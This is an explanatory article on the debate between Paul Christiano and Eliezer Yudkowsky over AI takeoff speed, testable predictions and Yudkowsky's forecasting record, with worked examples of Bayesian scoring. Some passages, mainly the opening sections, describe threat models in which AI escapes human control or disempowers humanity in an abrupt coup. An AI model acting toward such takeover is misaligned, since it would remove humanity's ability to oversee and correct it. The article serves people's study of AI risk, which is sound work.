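# Paul Christiano's challenge to Eliezer Yudkowsky over testable predictions and track record on AI risk

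## What Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky are American AI safety researchers. Both think advanced AI could plausibly destroy humanity, and for years they have argued about what would happen in the lead-up. In 2021 and 2022 the argument turned to evidence. Yudkowsky was very confident that catastrophe would come. Christiano argued that if Yudkowsky had learned this view from experience, he should also be able to make better forecasts of nearer events, and that Yudkowsky had not put such forecasts on record.

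Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want from them. He still headed it in November 2026, according to the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). Earlier he led alignment research at OpenAI, where he helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that steers a model by people's ratings of its answers. He has also worked at the US government's AI Safety Institute. In September 2026 he announced in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) that he was joining the company's nonprofit board and its Safety and Security Committee. He was still on the board two months later, when *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) covered his public lectures in Toronto. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence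 Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, and has argued since the 2000s that a machine able to improve itself could escape human control very quickly.

### Common ground

Christiano shares many of Yudkowsky's worries about AI. *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) opens with a long list of agreements. He thinks powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity. Such systems could exist soon, quite possibly without a "fire alarm", an event that convinces everyone of the danger in time. They could take over in an abrupt coup that leaves people little chance to resist. Christiano also expects that once AI has a large effect on the world, it will take years to make the world unrecognisable, with a real chance of months, where most intellectuals assume decades.

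People usually settle technical disputes by trying things and watching them fail. Christiano grants that this may not be possible for alignment, because companies can build valuable AI products without solving it, so people will have to rely on careful reasoning more than usual for some of the highest-level questions. He therefore does not demand experimental evidence for every belief about AI risk.

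His worry has grown since. In his September 2026 statement he estimated a 4% risk that a rapid acceleration in AI would lead to catastrophic loss of control within the next year, and a 15% risk within three years. In November he told Patel that the one-year risk looked more like 10% than 1%.

### Two pictures of takeoff

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from having modest effects on the world to transforming it. According to the research group AI Impacts, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by duration, with slow ones lasting decades or centuries, moderate ones months or years, and fast ones minutes to days. In his 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds", Christiano proposed classifying them by economic growth instead. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. If no such four-year doubling comes first, the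 takeoff is fast.

"Slow" is a misleading word here, because Christiano's slow takeoff would be the fastest growth of the world economy in modern history. Doubling in four years means growing about 19% a year. The world economy has lately grown at 3 or 4% a year, a pace at which doubling takes around twenty years. Christiano stressed that AI changes the world more, and earlier, on his view than on the rival view. Yudkowsky thought this framing was disingenuous. "Earlier" here means earlier relative to the arrival of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), and the two views also disagree about when it will arrive.

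Christiano inherited the gradualist side of the argument from the economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky in 2008, but he was never certain that takeoff would be slow. In comments on the 2021 conversations, he gave about a 30% chance to a fast takeoff by his own test, and 10 to 20% to the stranger kind of world that Yudkowsky describes. Scott Alexander similarly reports in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that Christiano gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

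Yudkowsky does not expect an economic boom before AI kills everyone. In September 2021 he and Christiano went through the 2018 essay together in a chat room, and Yudkowsky said his main expectation was that growth would stay at about 5% a year and then everybody would fall over dead within seconds. He was willing to argue that no four-year doubling of output would come first, and called the point massively overdetermined. Part of his reason is regulation. Scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, and the remaining time goes to getting permission, so an AI that designs one in an hour changes little. AIs that could build houses cheaply would face the same laws that stop people from building them. On this view, output stays on its trend until some AI is capable enough to ignore the regulators.

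The test has a weakness for both sides, because it measures output, which can lag behind ability. A small model in the LessWrong thread *A slow takeoff might still look fast* shows that smooth growth can fail Christiano's test if it is steep enough. Suppose AI can replace human work perfectly and its output triples every year. World output first doubles within a year when AI output grows from one to three times human output, raising the total from two to four times human output. Over the four years before that doubling began, AI output rose from about an eightieth of human output to equal it, so the total almost doubled, and ordinary growth supplies the rest. This takeoff just barely counts as slow. If AI output instead grows tenfold a year, just as smoothly, the first one-year doubling starts when AI output is only an eighth of human output, and no four-year doubling precedes it.

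### Crowded fields and critical masses

Christiano argues that a worse version of a technology is easier to build than a better one, so it usually comes first. Before anyone has an AI that could take over the world, someone will have a slightly less able one, which would already be worth a fortune and changing everything. He made the same point about speed in the 2021 chat. If a system can "foom" (improve itself explosively) in a day, then some system years earlier could have done it in a month, and that one would have got there first. Likewise, AI should overtake human researchers at AI research when it is about as fast as they are, with capability doubling in about a year. The next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. He asked why AI would overtake them only once a doubling takes ten seconds.

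When Christiano and Yudkowsky returned to the subject in November 2021, Christiano summarized his view in two rules of thumb. If many people are working on a problem and making steady progress, giant jumps are surprising. If a problem is worth a lot of money, many people will be working on it. He meant both as claims about what is typical, and he allowed for exceptions. The rules also explain the jumps that did happen. AlphaGo, the Go program with which DeepMind beat the best human players, jumped ahead because a large, well-equipped lab had entered a field where individual programmers had set the standard. Christiano estimated that even this jump was worth only a few years of ordinary progress. In his view, AI that could transform the world would come from an industry with trillions already invested in it, where no one could jump ahead the same way.

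Yudkowsky accepts that worse versions come first but denies that Christiano's conclusion follows. An almost-critical nuclear pile existed at the University of Chicago an hour before the first critical one. A pile's behaviour depends on its multiplication factor, the average number of new fissions that each fission sets off. After ten thousand generations, a reaction with a factor of 0.999 has almost died out, while one with a factor of 1.001 has grown some 22,000-fold, though the factors differ by only a fifth of one percent. Yudkowsky thinks self-improving AI could behave like this, with a mediocre self-improver preceding a great one by a month or an hour. His other stock example is the Wright Flyer, because the brothers' earlier prototypes were not aeroplanes that flew 80% slower.

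Yudkowsky relies most on the example of chimpanzees, which have at least 95% of the brain machinery that humans have but far less than 10% of the effect on the world. "Takeoff Speeds" answers that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas engineers will be trying to make AI useful at every step, so its usefulness should rise more evenly. Yudkowsky replied that this difference does not change what the example shows. Natural selection adds only a few genes at a time. If a few genes turned a chimp-like brain into one that could eventually build spaceships, then some small design changes unlock very wide abilities, and AI researchers may stumble on one.

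That last inference seems sound as evidence that such a jump is possible, but we can't tell from a single case how often such jumps happen. Christiano's rules rest on many more cases, but these come from technologies that did not do their own research. Christiano also conceded in November that the way humans outpaced every competitor looks more like Yudkowsky's model than his own.

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree most directly about whether world-shaking AI will come from a mainstream line of research. Yudkowsky asked whether Christiano's view requires this. Christiano agreed that his view depended on something like it, and said he expected any such line to have far more work behind it than language models had in 2021. Yudkowsky reads the history of technology differently. He points to the Wright brothers, who accounted for a tiny part of all spending on travelling machines, and to the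 first atomic pile, which was a side project compared with the world's military research. He could imagine powerful AI coming from mainstream, heavily funded research, though he thought this less like the history he knew, and he expected everybody to die in that case too.

The speed of takeoff affects what people worried about AI risk should do now. If takeoff is fast, the danger will look no more obvious later than it does today, so the hard technical problems need work at once. If it is slow, the world will look very different by the time it matters, so building up governments and institutions becomes more worthwhile. *MIRI Conversations: Technology Forecasting and Gradualism*, a summary of the debate for the Effective Altruism Forum, gives this as a main reason to care about the debate.

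### Why next year's news settles so little

Christiano and Yudkowsky often make the same near-term forecasts for different reasons. If a benchmark has improved steadily for five years, both expect it to improve again next year. Christiano expects this because he thinks progress in busy fields is mostly smooth, and Yudkowsky because he thinks AI has not yet reached the point where progress would accelerate sharply. Yudkowsky said much the same in a comment under the published log. He described his own story as business as usual until the world starts to end sharply, and Christiano's as smooth growth until that growth ends the world. In the meantime, he said, both men forecast the near future by extending straight lines while there are straight lines to extend. Christiano found this plausible but doubted that the agreement went very deep, and offered to bet on almost anything.

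The output test is lopsided in the same way. A four-year doubling of output driven by AI would be publicly visible support for Christiano, perhaps years before any disaster. Christiano himself pointed out that Yudkowsky would win the test only when the world ends.

A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would show it to be wrong. Views about technology are usually only partly falsifiable, because they make some events unlikely without ruling them out. In November 2021 Yudkowsky suggested that a new program, EfficientZero, had falsified Christiano's view if the reports were true. It learned Atari games from perhaps a quarter of the data that the best comparable method needed. Christiano did not change his view. He guessed that the two previous years had brought gains of about fourfold and twofold, and said that few people had been competing on that measure. Asked what would count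 against him, he named a big commercial application of AI that came from a clever insight in an uncrowded field. Yudkowsky had said in September that 10% growth plainly caused by AI would sound much more like Christiano's story coming true, but that his own model did not rule it out.

When neither view forbids an event, the sensible question is which of them expected it more. The likelihood ratio answers that: the probability one person gave to what happened, divided by the probability the other gave to it. The participants spoke loosely of "Bayes points", after Bayes' rule, which says how far evidence should shift a belief. Taking the base-2 logarithm of the ratio turns the points into bits, which add up from one event to the next:

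score of A against B, in bits = log₂(A's probability for what happened ÷ B's probability for it)

Suppose A gives an event a 20% chance and B gives it 10%. If it happens, A gains one bit because A's probability was twice B's. An onlooker who began with even odds on whose view was better should now favour A by two to one. If it doesn't happen, A loses about 0.17 bits, because A gave that outcome 80% and B gave it 90%. It takes about six such events not happening to cancel A's gain from one that does.

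Christiano's complaint about surprises follows from this arithmetic. He told Yudkowsky that nobody earns much credit by pointing to isolated events that Christiano would have given 10%, unless they can say that they gave such events a higher probability without taking too much from the boring 90%. Nor does either man score when they agree. If both give an event 70% and it happens, the ratio of their probabilities is 1 and the score is zero.

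### How the argument unfolded

- **February 2018.** Christiano publishes "Takeoff Speeds", with the output-doubling test and his replies to the arguments for a fast takeoff.
- **September to November 2021.** Yudkowsky comments on the essay line by line on 14 September, and the two men debate it that night. According to the index kept by MIRI, they pick the subject up again from 20 to 24 September, joined by the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, and finish with a conversation on predictions and human evolution that runs from 19 October to 27 November. MIRI starts publishing the lightly edited logs in November.
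- **June 2022.** Yudkowsky publishes "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", a numbered catalogue of reasons to expect that powerful AI will kill everyone. Christiano answers later that month with his list of agreements and disagreements, and near the end of it asks Yudkowsky for predictions.

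## Christiano's case that a well-supported view should predict better

Christiano's challenge began as an answer to a taunt Yudkowsky made near the end of his comments on "Takeoff Speeds". In the chat log by Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky wrote that the people who found the essay convincing were the sort who had fallen for Robin Hanson's arguments in 2008 and then got "caught flatfooted by AlphaGo and GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2". GPT-3 is a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, and AlphaFold 2 is a DeepMind program that predicts protein shapes. Yudkowsky said that on Hanson's view, progress at Go should have been smooth, and some rival should have had a program 90% as good as AlphaFold 2 before DeepMind built it.

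Christiano objected the same night. He argued that anyone who can say whom events will surprise must be making some kind of prediction, and that Yudkowsky should state his in advance. Christiano was willing to accept that their deepest disagreement might have no observable consequences before the end. But in that case, he said, Yudkowsky should not credit his own worldview with great predictions or fault the rival view for bad ones.

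Yudkowsky did not withdraw the claim. In November he added that events since his debate with Hanson about sudden AI growth had supported his view more than Hanson's. He also thought he had been ahead of most early effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good) in seeing how much artificial general intelligence (AGI) would matter. AGI is AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

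### The offer to bet

In November 2021, in a comment under the newly published log, Christiano offered to bet Yudkowsky on any topic in AI, science or technology, and let him choose the topic. If Yudkowsky's forecasts proved about as good as his own wherever they disagreed, he said, he would take Yudkowsky's views more seriously. To get things moving, he listed areas where he expected to win:

- scores on machine-learning benchmarks one, two or five years ahead, for instance in theorem proving or coding
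- practical tasks such as translation and self-driving
- investment in AI research, and the market value of AI companies
- the size of the improvements that new papers report over earlier results
- technologies outside AI, such as solar power and fusion

He also suggested ways to turn a general outlook into numerical predictions. For example, the two could pick ten quantities and forecast how many would have a year with four times as much change as any previous year.

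Christiano had several reasons to expect his forecasts to differ from Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky often says that trends look straight only in hindsight. Christiano thought they mostly look straight in advance too, and he couldn't see how that difference could fail to show up in their forecasts. He also put lower odds than Yudkowsky on trend breaks, where a measured quantity moves much faster than its past trend suggests, and thought he knew modern machine learning better than Yudkowsky did. He admitted that he constantly saw things that looked like evidence for Yudkowsky's view, such as a paper with a surprisingly large effect, but said he saw more evidence against it. He wanted the forecasts in advance because he might have been fooling himself about that balance.

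Yudkowsky replied that Christiano could write up his own view of the next five years and get credit for it later, whether or not anyone disagreed. Christiano answered that he had no deep secret about the world to reveal and that most of what he expected was not bold. He said that he and Yudkowsky disagreed modestly on many questions, and that these differences would only show up if both gave numbers. By his account, the talks had stalled because Yudkowsky gave no probability distributions, not because their distributions matched.

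Yudkowsky also denied that he owed anyone a bet. He had said that AlphaGo surprised gradualists, but he did not see why this meant he should already know what to bet on now. That would be a fair defence if he had been talking only about Hanson in 2008, but he had also said that readers of Christiano's essay were prone to the same surprises. A lasting weakness like that ought to show up again.

Christiano conceded in turn that he wasn't sure betting was a good use of anyone's time, and that if it wasn't, it had been particularly bad of him to claim the high ground. He had found Yudkowsky's reading of his essay condescending and wanted a neat way to show that Yudkowsky was wrong.

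### From twenty years of evidence to better forecasts

Seven months later, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano turned the offer into an argument about where Yudkowsky's confidence comes from. He thinks Yudkowsky raises many good considerations but asserts his conclusions far more strongly than his written arguments justify, so the confidence must have another source. Much of it seems to come from intuitions and habits of thought that Yudkowsky feels experience has confirmed, and Christiano supposes Yudkowsky would point to the last 20 years as evidence.

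But if 20 years of events favoured those intuitions over other people's, someone using them should have found the events less surprising than others did. That advantage should continue unless something has changed. Christiano therefore says we should "very strongly expect" Yudkowsky to be able to state systematically better forecasts than people who don't share his intuitions. If there are no such forecasts, that is a reason to doubt that the 20 years supplied much evidence, or at least to ask for an explanation.

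The conclusion concerns only the part of Yudkowsky's confidence that goes beyond his arguments. In a comment under the post, Christiano said his own estimate of the chance of losing control to AI was more like 20% than 99.99%, so he was not saying that the danger was small.

A hypothetical calculation gives a sense of the advantage Christiano is asking for. Suppose 20 years of events were 1,000 times as probable on Yudkowsky's way of thinking as on a rival's. That is about 10 bits of evidence, or half a bit a year. At the same rate, five more years should yield about 2.5 bits, or odds of roughly 5.6 to 1 in Yudkowsky's favour.

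The number of questions this takes depends on how sharply the two disagree. Suppose the rival gives every event 50%, while the better forecaster gives 80% to events that happen 80% of the time. Each question yields about 0.28 bits on average, and nine questions are enough. If the better forecaster instead gives 60% to events that happen 60% of the time, the average drops to 0.03 bits and it takes about 86 questions.

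All of this assumes that evidence keeps arriving at a steady rate. If it comes in rare, large pieces, we can infer little from five uneventful years about what people learned in the previous 20.

Christiano allowed two other ways to justify such confidence. One is explicit argument. A mathematician can have excellent intuitions about which theorems are true from having proved many similar ones, without running any experiments. But when two such mathematicians disagree about a theorem, they settle it by proof. Christiano argued that if Yudkowsky's intuitions were of this kind, he should write out the arguments and address objections. The other way is practical success, such as reaching technological goals or finishing projects that require getting the details of the world right. Christiano thought Yudkowsky had no such record. He didn't fault Yudkowsky for this, but said it gave him more reason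 to expect forecasts or careful arguments.

One commenter objected that experts may have correct intuitions long before they can explain them, and that their confidence should depend on being right, not on how easily they can persuade other people. Another commenter, who had debated Yudkowsky in 2021, accepted the point about explanation but thought experts still have to ground such intuitions in predictions of some sort, including the many small ones involved in getting anything done. This commenter had pressed Yudkowsky for predictions instead of explanations after the fact. Yudkowsky had seemed confused that anyone cared about the difference, and the commenter came away with less faith in his intuitions.

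### Untestable, untested or wrong

Christiano makes three complaints about Yudkowsky's view, in different places: that nobody can test it, that people could test it but haven't, and that it has already done badly. People often conflate these complaints.

In the September chat, Christiano came close to calling Yudkowsky's view untestable. He told Yudkowsky that it seemed to predict crazy things at the end and nothing crazy beforehand, so he could not tell what it ruled out. In the 2022 post, he complained that Yudkowsky tends to identify something that will matter in the long run and then assert, without argument, that it will matter soon. His example was the idea that AI systems will learn to cooperate by reading each other's code. Christiano suspected that Yudkowsky saw no conflict with the evidence so far because such predictions "only kick in at some later point". He said this was part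 of what made Yudkowsky's record impossible to assess, and that Yudkowsky was greatly overrating it in hindsight.

Christiano's offer to bet assumes the opposite, that Yudkowsky's view is testable and that Yudkowsky has not tested it. He makes the same assumption in the 2022 post, where he wrote that if Yudkowsky had been making concrete predictions over the previous ten years, he would have been losing a lot of them to people more like Christiano. Christiano was guessing how such predictions would have turned out, not reporting that Yudkowsky had made predictions and lost.

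Christiano also says Yudkowsky got some things wrong. In the September chat he said that Yudkowsky's views, as far as they implied anything about 2015 to 2020, had been much more wrong than right. In 2022 he named two mistakes. Yudkowsky had bet that physicists were wrong about the Higgs boson, a particle whose discovery they announced in 2012, and he had said that real AI would probably come from a small group rather than a large industry.

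A single claim cannot be both untestable and refuted, so these complaints must be about different claims. The forecast of an abrupt end may well be untestable until late, but a belief about how often trends break can be tested every year. Christiano's argument about the 20 years is strong if Yudkowsky's confidence rests on general beliefs like that one. The argument also makes it harder to defend the view by calling it untestable, because it is hard to see how AlphaGo could have counted for the view if nothing before the end can count against it.

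### What counts as a track record

People were already arguing about Yudkowsky's record a month before Christiano's post. Jotto999 (2022), in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, compared him to a financial pundit who keeps warning that a recession may be coming, declines to say when, and takes credit after every fall in the market. Jotto999 argued that forecasts make a track record only if people state them beforehand, give probabilities, and use wording clear enough that everyone can agree on what happened. Jotto999 also required enough forecasts to rule out luck and cherry-picking. After a commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky had never literally claimed a great forecasting record, Jotto999 changed "claimed" to "implied".

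Jotto999 also addressed the objection that short-term questions cannot show how good someone's long-term judgment is. He granted that people who forecast AI well over three years may still do no better than chance over 30, but argued that they should have a better chance of forecasting well over 30 years than people who have never shown they can do it over three. This is a weaker version of Christiano's inference, and it doesn't depend on evidence arriving at a steady rate.

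Jotto999 was especially annoyed that Yudkowsky mocked the forecasters on Metaculus, a website that collects and scores probability forecasts, without entering any of his own. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he had made a successful advance prediction. When the site's expected date for a weak form of AGI moved about five years closer in April 2022, he had asked aloud what it would be in another three years. He said his question implied that the date would move again, which it did within a month.

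Other readers were not impressed. Eli Tyre pointed out that if the date had not moved, Yudkowsky could have said he was only asking a question. A user called artifex gave an 80% chance that Metaculus's date for general AI would come five years closer at some point in the next three years, and thought most forecasters there would have said the same. Even if Yudkowsky had been certain of it, he would have scored only a third of a bit better than someone who gave it 80%. According to artifex, the date also moved in both directions, from 2036 in July 2022 to 2043 that September, and later to 2038.

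### The informal record

If looser statements also count, the Hanson debate matters most, since Yudkowsky himself relies on it. In a book by Hanson and Yudkowsky, Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool that was about to burst out and dominate most industries, and asked what could convince an investor that it had even a tiny chance of doing so. Yudkowsky answered that UberTool would have to be doing something on the order of the invention of animal brains or human brains.

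In the comments under Jotto999's post, Christiano judged that Yudkowsky's views of 2008 had held up better overall than Hanson's, though he didn't think Yudkowsky clearly had the upper hand in the debate itself. He thought Hanson's estimate that human-level AI was about 300 years away looked crazy. Hanson had based it on asking researchers how far their fields had come. One of them, Melanie Mitchell, had reported 5% progress in 20 years towards human-level reasoning by analogy. Christiano tried ten puzzles of the kind she used on an OpenAI model, and it got nine right. Another commenter, Zack Davis, recalled that Hanson had expected AI to make use of CYC, a hand-built database of common-sense facts, well before it could make use of ordinary human writing, which is the reverse of what happened with language models. Davis added that this kind of scoring is too subjective to count as a forecasting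 record, because people can nearly always find a reason why events surprised them less than their opponents.

Christiano thought two of Yudkowsky's important claims were doing poorly by 2022. The first was that AI would pass quickly from mediocre to excellent human performance, which had fared badly in one field after another. The second was that a handful of people could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world, whereas the leading AI projects now cost billions of dollars. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected that OpenAI had perhaps 30 people when it released GPT-2 and 60 when it released GPT-3. Christiano thought that fewer than ten had worked on GPT-2, and probably on GPT-3 too, but that neither model was anywhere near taking over the world. He acknowledged that the question was not yet settled. Ten months later, Davis counted 290 names on OpenAI's list of contributors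 to GPT-4, and Habryka agreed that this was evidence against his position.

So Yudkowsky can reasonably claim to have beaten Hanson, but that does little to support his case against Christiano, who shares Hanson's gradualism and rejects Hanson's timeline.

The Higgs bet carries less weight than the small-group claim. LessWrong's public list of bets showed two losses for Yudkowsky and no wins. One was at even odds. In the other, he staked 1 to win 20, which is worth doing if the chance of winning is above about 5%, so losing it is little evidence of poor judgment. In his favour, another commenter recalled that Yudkowsky had bought shares on 23 March 2020, the day the stock market hit its low for the year.

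AlphaGo is a stranger case, because Yudkowsky cites it as support although he bet the wrong way. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) argued that a later version of the program favoured his side against Hanson because it was simple, had gained ability very fast, and had put a single lab far ahead. Yet he also said that he would not have predicted the original AlphaGo and had lost money betting against the speed of its progress. His explanation was that he had differed from Hanson in the right direction, but not by enough. That may be right about Hanson, but anyone who bet on AlphaGo did better than Yudkowsky, so the episode can't show that his way of thinking produces better forecasts.

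It is also unclear how many people AlphaGo surprised. Yudkowsky remembered that superforecasters, people with a measured history of unusually accurate forecasts, had given it a 20% chance against the champion Lee Sedol, and that he hadn't disagreed. A reader looked up the forecasts from just before the match in March 2016 and found 65% on Good Judgment Open and 64% on Metaculus. Yudkowsky replied that both sites are open to people who are not superforecasters. AlphaGo had clearly broken the earlier trend, since Nick Bostrom's 2014 extrapolation from the progress of Go programs put a win over the world champion about a decade away. But by March 2016 DeepMind had announced a win over the European champion, and many forecasters had raised their estimates.

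### Garfinkel's post and the charge of a double standard

In June 2022, Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, published a post on the Effective Altruism Forum about how far people should defer to Yudkowsky. He listed dramatic predictions about technology by Yudkowsky that he thought were overconfident, and called the record "at best fairly mixed". For example, in his late teens and early twenties, Yudkowsky thought nanotechnology would probably kill everyone within a decade. Garfinkel concluded that Yudkowsky's risk estimates deserved no more weight than those of other established alignment researchers.

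Garfinkel acknowledged in the post that his examples were cherry-picked. He later added that he had not given enough support to his main claim about deference. He had used the examples that first came to mind from old papers, blog posts and mailing lists he had read some years before, and he said these could easily be a biased sample. He also said he would have softened or dropped one example about Yudkowsky's theoretical arguments. But he stood by his charge that Yudkowsky has a bias towards drama and overconfidence. He rejected some readers' comparison of the nanotechnology forecast to a silly high-school essay, because few young people start an organisation on the strength of such an essay, and because the old forecast closely resembles the one Yudkowsky makes now.

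One critic thought Garfinkel was asking the wrong question. The critic said that people who open up a new subject will get some big claims wrong, and that most others have cleaner records only because they never made any. Garfinkel agreed that Yudkowsky was unusually original, but said you can't judge from this whether the risk is 5% or 99%. I think Garfinkel is right. Originality is a good reason to listen to Yudkowsky's arguments, but Christiano was challenging Yudkowsky's confidence.

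Jotto999 shared Garfinkel's post approvingly, and Rob Bensinger of MIRI accused him of a double standard for insisting that only scored forecasts count when Yudkowsky cited loose successes, then welcoming a list of equally loose failures. Jotto999 answered that neither list was a real track record, but that it is fair to point out what someone got wrong if they have no scored record and suggest they have been anticipating events well. That seems a good defence of citing the failures, but they still don't measure how bad Yudkowsky's forecasting is.

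Bensinger also thought scored forecasts matter less than Jotto999 supposed. He said a hundred forecasts about AI benchmarks from each influential person would be useful, but would make up perhaps 1 to 10% of the evidence about how well those people reason about AGI. However, he and Yudkowsky believe that progress in machine learning is hard to predict, and if someone predicted it extremely well for several years, that would change their minds a good deal.

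## Yudkowsky's case that the end can be foreseen when the path cannot

Yudkowsky does not seem to have written a full reply to Christiano's 2022 post. He commented on a later review of it, but only to say that the reviewer had misdescribed his views on research. Readers have to piece together his answer on predictions from the 2021 conversations, a book he published in 2025, and comments by Rob Bensinger, his colleague at MIRI.

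### The Moon probe

Bensinger explains Yudkowsky's silence about the near term with a comparison to space travel. Someone who knows physics can work out that people will one day send a probe to the Moon, long before anyone can say when, or what rockets will do in five years. According to Bensinger, Yudkowsky never claimed to know how AI would develop from year to year, and if he had thought he had that skill, he would have been publishing such forecasts in 2010 or 2015.

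In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI write that the preferences of a mature AI are "practically impossible to predict, and vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own" (quoted in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025). The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy credits Yudkowsky with an argument that would connect these two claims. If a rocket's designers overlook something important, the rocket is much more likely to blow up than to use less fuel. If a good future is a similarly narrow target, everything we don't know about AI lowers our chance of hitting it.

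This is an explicit argument, so by Christiano's rule it needs no track record. It assumes that the target is narrow compared with how well people can aim, which is much of what alignment researchers disagree about. It also can't justify more confidence than its reasoning supports, and Christiano's complaint was that Yudkowsky was more confident than his arguments justified.

The Moon comparison only partly helps Yudkowsky. Physicists could foresee a Moon probe because their theory had already passed many tests on other subjects, such as the motions of planets, tides and cannonballs. By the same standard, Yudkowsky wouldn't need to give dates or intermediate steps, but he would still have to say what else his theory gets right.

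Christiano had pressed a similar point in November 2021, in a discussion with Yudkowsky about machine translation. Yudkowsky thought that much better translation was within reach and that people could keep missing this indefinitely. Christiano asked why they wouldn't also miss the route to world-changing AI, leaving Google to make slow, boring progress there too. He argued that if Yudkowsky expected some new idea to crush the established players in transformative AI, he should give it better odds in translation. Christiano couldn't see why the chance should be 50% for transformative AI and under 10% for translation. He asked for a better comparison if translation was a bad one.

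Yudkowsky doubted that we can learn anything about AGI from other technologies. AI Impacts had been collecting histories of things like bridge lengths to see how often progress jumps. In the September log by Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, he pictured Christiano and the researcher Carl Shulman when the first hominids appeared, measuring how high various species fly to estimate how surprising it would be for one to leave the atmosphere. He expects AGI to simply happen one day, like the Wright brothers' flight, and not as the climax of a story about earlier technology.

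Earlier the same day, in reply to Bensinger, Shulman had defended the histories, saying that they include past computer science and show how rarely one idea changes everything when thousands or millions of people are contributing. He expected AI progress to accelerate wildly once AI helped with AI research, but he called a huge algorithmic leap at exactly that moment a "separate, additional miracle". Cotra noted that Shulman puts the risk of doom higher than Christiano does, so he isn't simply more optimistic than Yudkowsky's other critics. His argument is a good reason to think such a leap unlikely, though it can't rule one out.

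### Whose trend is it?

Yudkowsky also thought he and Christiano found so little to bet on because each believed his own model followed from observing the present-day world, and so was disappointed when he asked the other for a bold prediction about it. Yudkowsky wanted Christiano to publish something about the next few years that no ordinary superforecaster would say. He considered Christiano's world of tightly connected, predictable trends a strange and narrow vision that ought to imply such predictions. Christiano didn't think his view was strange, so he had trouble answering the request.

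Cotra pointed out that Christiano had offered to bet on any quantity Yudkowsky liked. Yudkowsky replied that a bet needs an actual disagreement, and that he could not look up something superforecasters were very confident about and demand that Christiano bet against it.

Cotra then proposed a basket of benchmarks, each with a trend relating model size to performance. The two men could bet on whether more than a certain number of these trends would break upward within two or three years. Yudkowsky agreed in principle, but he expected them to get stuck on what counts as a break and what probabilities to assign.

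Yudkowsky imagined how an attempt to agree on a bet would go. In his scenario, AI systems have been taking less and less time to get from human level at a task to far beyond it. Christiano admires this trend and wants to bet that it will continue. Yudkowsky objects, "No that is MY trend", because he thinks Christiano's worldview should have predicted a constant time. Christiano answers that he is allowed to follow trends like any other superforecaster, and they make no bet.

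Another reason Yudkowsky expected benchmark trends to hold was that people work to raise whatever score is being measured, even if the underlying ability doesn't keep up. He thought a human's sense of how intelligent a system seems would be harder to fool, but also much harder to bet on. He suggested that he and Christiano might do better if they couldn't look at a graph and knew only, say, the values for 2010 and 2011.

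The imagined exchange describes a real difficulty, because two people who fit their forecasts to the same data tend to agree even if their theories differ. Christiano replied that this would be "fine and symmetrical", as long as Yudkowsky stopped saying that gradualist reasoning fails in practice.

Bensinger later defended Yudkowsky's willingness to bet, saying that Yudkowsky had repeatedly proposed that Christiano list many concrete predictions of what smooth progress looks like. Yudkowsky expected the future to be less predictable, so he would bet, at least weakly, against the list as a whole. A critic objected that only Christiano would risk being proved wrong, while Yudkowsky judged him against some unknown baseline in his head.

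Yudkowsky could have met that objection by giving a single probability that Christiano's forecasts would be right, even if he couldn't foresee the path himself. Suppose Christiano gives ranges for ten quantities, with 90% confidence in each, and Yudkowsky gives each range only a 70% chance of being right. Under logarithmic scoring, Christiano gains 0.36 bits on Yudkowsky for each quantity that lands inside its range and loses 1.58 for each that doesn't. Christiano finishes 1.7 bits ahead if nine land inside, but Yudkowsky finishes 2.2 bits ahead if only seven do.

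Yudkowsky preferred to work backward from the end and ask whether various events would feel more like his world or Christiano's. He said that spending $50 billion on one model would feel a little more like Christiano's world, and spending $10 trillion much more so. So would ordinary, fairly good programmers earning $20 million a year. He noted that these events could only favor Christiano's view, and asked Christiano for one that would favor his own.

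Yudkowsky himself suggested a machine proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, before AI caused an economic boom. Christiano gave a one in three chance that an automated proof would come before sustained world growth of 7% a year. Yudkowsky put the chance of a proof before the end of the world at about 65% if there was plenty of time left and 40% if there were only about five years. Christiano then said that a proof wouldn't surprise him much, because he wasn't sure where formal mathematics ranked among the useful things AI could do. The Riemann hypothesis was proved with AI in November 2026, before any such boom. Given what Christiano had said beforehand, the proof does little to settle which of them is right.

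### Rare, large pieces of evidence

A few uneventful years may also provide little evidence. Yudkowsky argued in November 2021 that even sharp, jerky progress must look slow almost all the time. In a jerky world, Christiano would win "soft steady Bayes points in most weeks", and Yudkowsky would win back more once every year or two. Christiano agreed that people should judge the two views over a whole portfolio of events.

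Suppose one view gives a 10% chance of a jump each year and the other gives 2%.

- A calm year costs the first view log₂(0.98 ÷ 0.90), or about 0.12 bits.
- A jump earns it log₂(0.10 ÷ 0.02), or about 2.3 bits, which pays for almost 19 calm years.
- Five calm years in a row have a 59% chance even if the first view is right, and cost it about 0.6 bits.

So anyone who gave up on the first view after five calm years would be overreacting. But the same arithmetic limits how much its holder could have learned earlier. If the view is right, the evidence for it grows by about 0.12 bits a year on average, counting jumps. That comes to about 2.4 bits in 20 years, or odds of roughly 5 to 1. Reaching 1,000 to 1 would take about five jumps in 20 years, but the view predicts only two. If Yudkowsky excuses a quiet period by saying that evidence is rare, he can't easily also say that two decades of events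 made him nearly certain.

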